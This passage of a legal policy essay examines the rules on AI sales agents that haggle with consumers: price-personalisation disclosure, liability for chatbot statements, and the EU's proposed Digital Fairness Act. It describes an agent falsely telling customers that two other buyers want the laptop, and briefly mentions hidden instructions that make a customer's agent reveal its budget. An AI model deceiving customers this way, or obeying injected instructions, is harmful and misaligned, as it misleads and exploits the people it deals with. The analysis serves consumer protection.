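Under the proposed duty, a business should disclose personalisation where consumers reasonably expect that their data won't affect the price (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It should also disclose the basis for the personalisation and the type of data used. People who haggle know that their offers will affect the price, but they may not know that their browsing history or their answers to the agent's questions will too.

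Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to tell consumers, before a distance contract such as an online purchase, if they personalised the price based on automated decision-making. Traders don't have to disclose the data they used or what others pay. The law that added this duty describes traders who profile consumers to assess their purchasing power. An agent that estimates a customer's budget from a conversation does something very similar.

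The table applies the three rules to different ways in which the agent might arrive at $870. Courts may read them more narrowly.

| What the agent used | New York | FTC proposal | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the customer's offers, under one formula for everyone | Arguable | Probably no duty to disclose | Arguable |
| A budget it inferred from the chat | Probably covered | Covered if the customer wouldn't expect it | Probably covered |
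| Purchase history or home address | Covered | Covered unless the customer would expect it | Covered |

Treating all three alike would make little sense. If every haggled price carried a notice, customers would learn nothing new from it in the first case, and might then ignore it in the other two. The FTC's approach handles this best because it depends on what the customer expects and requires the shop to name the data. It is also the hardest to apply, since a shop has to judge what a reasonable customer thinks is happening in the chat.

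### Who answers for the agent's statements and promises

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the reduction wasn't available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

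Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

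The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned negligent misrepresentation, so it doesn't establish that every promise by a chatbot is a contract. Its reasoning is still persuasive for sales agents, because a shop that profits when its agent sells a laptop for $850 can't reasonably disown what the agent wrote to get that price.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs, or a program and a person, can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. So if the shop's agent agrees to $650, the shop can't get out of the sale merely because no employee approved it.

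A business may escape a deal its agent made if the customer knew that the price was a mistake. Someone who tricks an agent into selling a laptop for one dollar has a weak claim, because courts generally don't let a person take advantage of an obvious error. That rule is harder to apply when two programs make the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the trades. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it would be difficult to apply to an agent that learned its tactics in training, because its developers may not know what those tactics are.

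The same difficulty arises in fraud claims. If an agent invents two buyers without being told to, its owner may not have known that the statement was false. The customer can instead try claiming negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, or rely on a consumer law that doesn't require intent. Once complaints or tests have shown the company that its agent makes false statements, it is much harder for the company to argue that it didn't know.

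Shops often get their agents from another company, as Nibble's clients do. The customer would ordinarily still bring a claim against the shop, because the shop made the sale. The shop can seek compensation from the agent's supplier if their contract allows it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an excessive price.

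If the customer also uses an agent, it is less clear who bears a loss. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held that the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer-crime law. By analogy, a purchase by the agent would be the user's purchase. But the case was about website access and didn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its user's budget.

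Existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide that loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader, according to CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a summary of a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the think tank. The summary also notes that the law protects consumers from manipulative design but doesn't give their agents equivalent protection. If the shop's agent falsely tells the customer's agent that two other people want the laptop, the customer may never see the claim. Misleading someone's representative should count as misleading that person, but the directive's test of an average consumer wasn't written for software. The test is even harder to apply to hidden instructions that make the customer's agent reveal the customer's budget.

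### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

The Act would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Of the three sentences, "Two other people want it" would be the most clearly affected. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban false claims that products are almost sold out. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the list of banned practices would have 62 entries. Ten would cover manipulative designs, including one on creating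 an impression of scarcity. If the sentence falls under that entry, a regulator would no longer have to show that it was likely to affect the customer's decision.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a general ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers would apply to every trader with an online interface. In some large cross-border cases, the Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

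The proposal's rules on AI agents mainly concern the customer's side. Article 26 covers software that traders provide to consumers and that can make contracts on the consumers' behalf. On first use, the customer would choose to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. If the agent's provider earns a commission from the laptop shop, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the customer had chosen. Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty. The shop's own bargaining agent seems to fall outside Article 26 if it makes contracts only for the shop.

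Article 13 would ban pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reasonably concludes that this makes the ban narrower than it sounds. The ban might apply more often to bargaining agents, because customers tell them personal details. If a customer writes that they have just lost their job and can't think straight, a court would have to decide whether the trader "knows" this because its software received the message.

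### Arguments for and against new rules

Opponents of new rules can fairly point out that much of the worst conduct is already illegal. Before the Commission published its proposal, A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, observed that recent consumer reforms were still settling in while investigations and class actions increased. Rules written now may suit today's chatbots but fit badly in three years. The evidence that AI haggling makes ordinary customers pay more is thin, since most of the striking results come from models bargaining with other models.

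The case for new rules is strongest where the existing ones leave a gap or are hard to enforce. A false claim in a chat is harder to catch than one in a public advertisement because only one customer sees it, and that customer can't tell that the two other buyers don't exist. The loss is seldom worth a lawsuit. If shops had to keep conversations, along with the offers and limits in force at the time, a regulator could check thousands of such claims against their records. This would make the existing ban on deception more effective without adding another definition of manipulation.

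CERRE argues that waiting too long to settle liability is now the greater risk, because the EU regulated large online platforms only after they had become entrenched. This argument is persuasive for the basic question of who pays when an agent makes an unauthorised purchase, because companies and customers both need an answer and it doesn't depend on predicting how persuasive agents will become.

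People disagree more about personal prices. Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for disclosure, limits on harmful uses of personal data, and consumer control over how that data affects prices. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants to ban dynamic price increases after a customer has selected a product. That would stop an agent from raising its price once the customer seems keen, but not from asking everyone for $1,000 and lowering the price only for those who refuse. A shop that wanted to keep its profits could easily switch to the second method.

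A ban on all individual prices would close that loophole, but it would also end honest haggling and the discounts it gets some customers. Restricting the data the agent can use seems a better compromise. The agent could base its price on the customer's offers and rival prices, but not on an address, a purchase history or an answer the customer gave for another purpose. Regulators could check this with testers who follow a script, though they would find it much harder to tell whether the agent had used a remark in the conversation.
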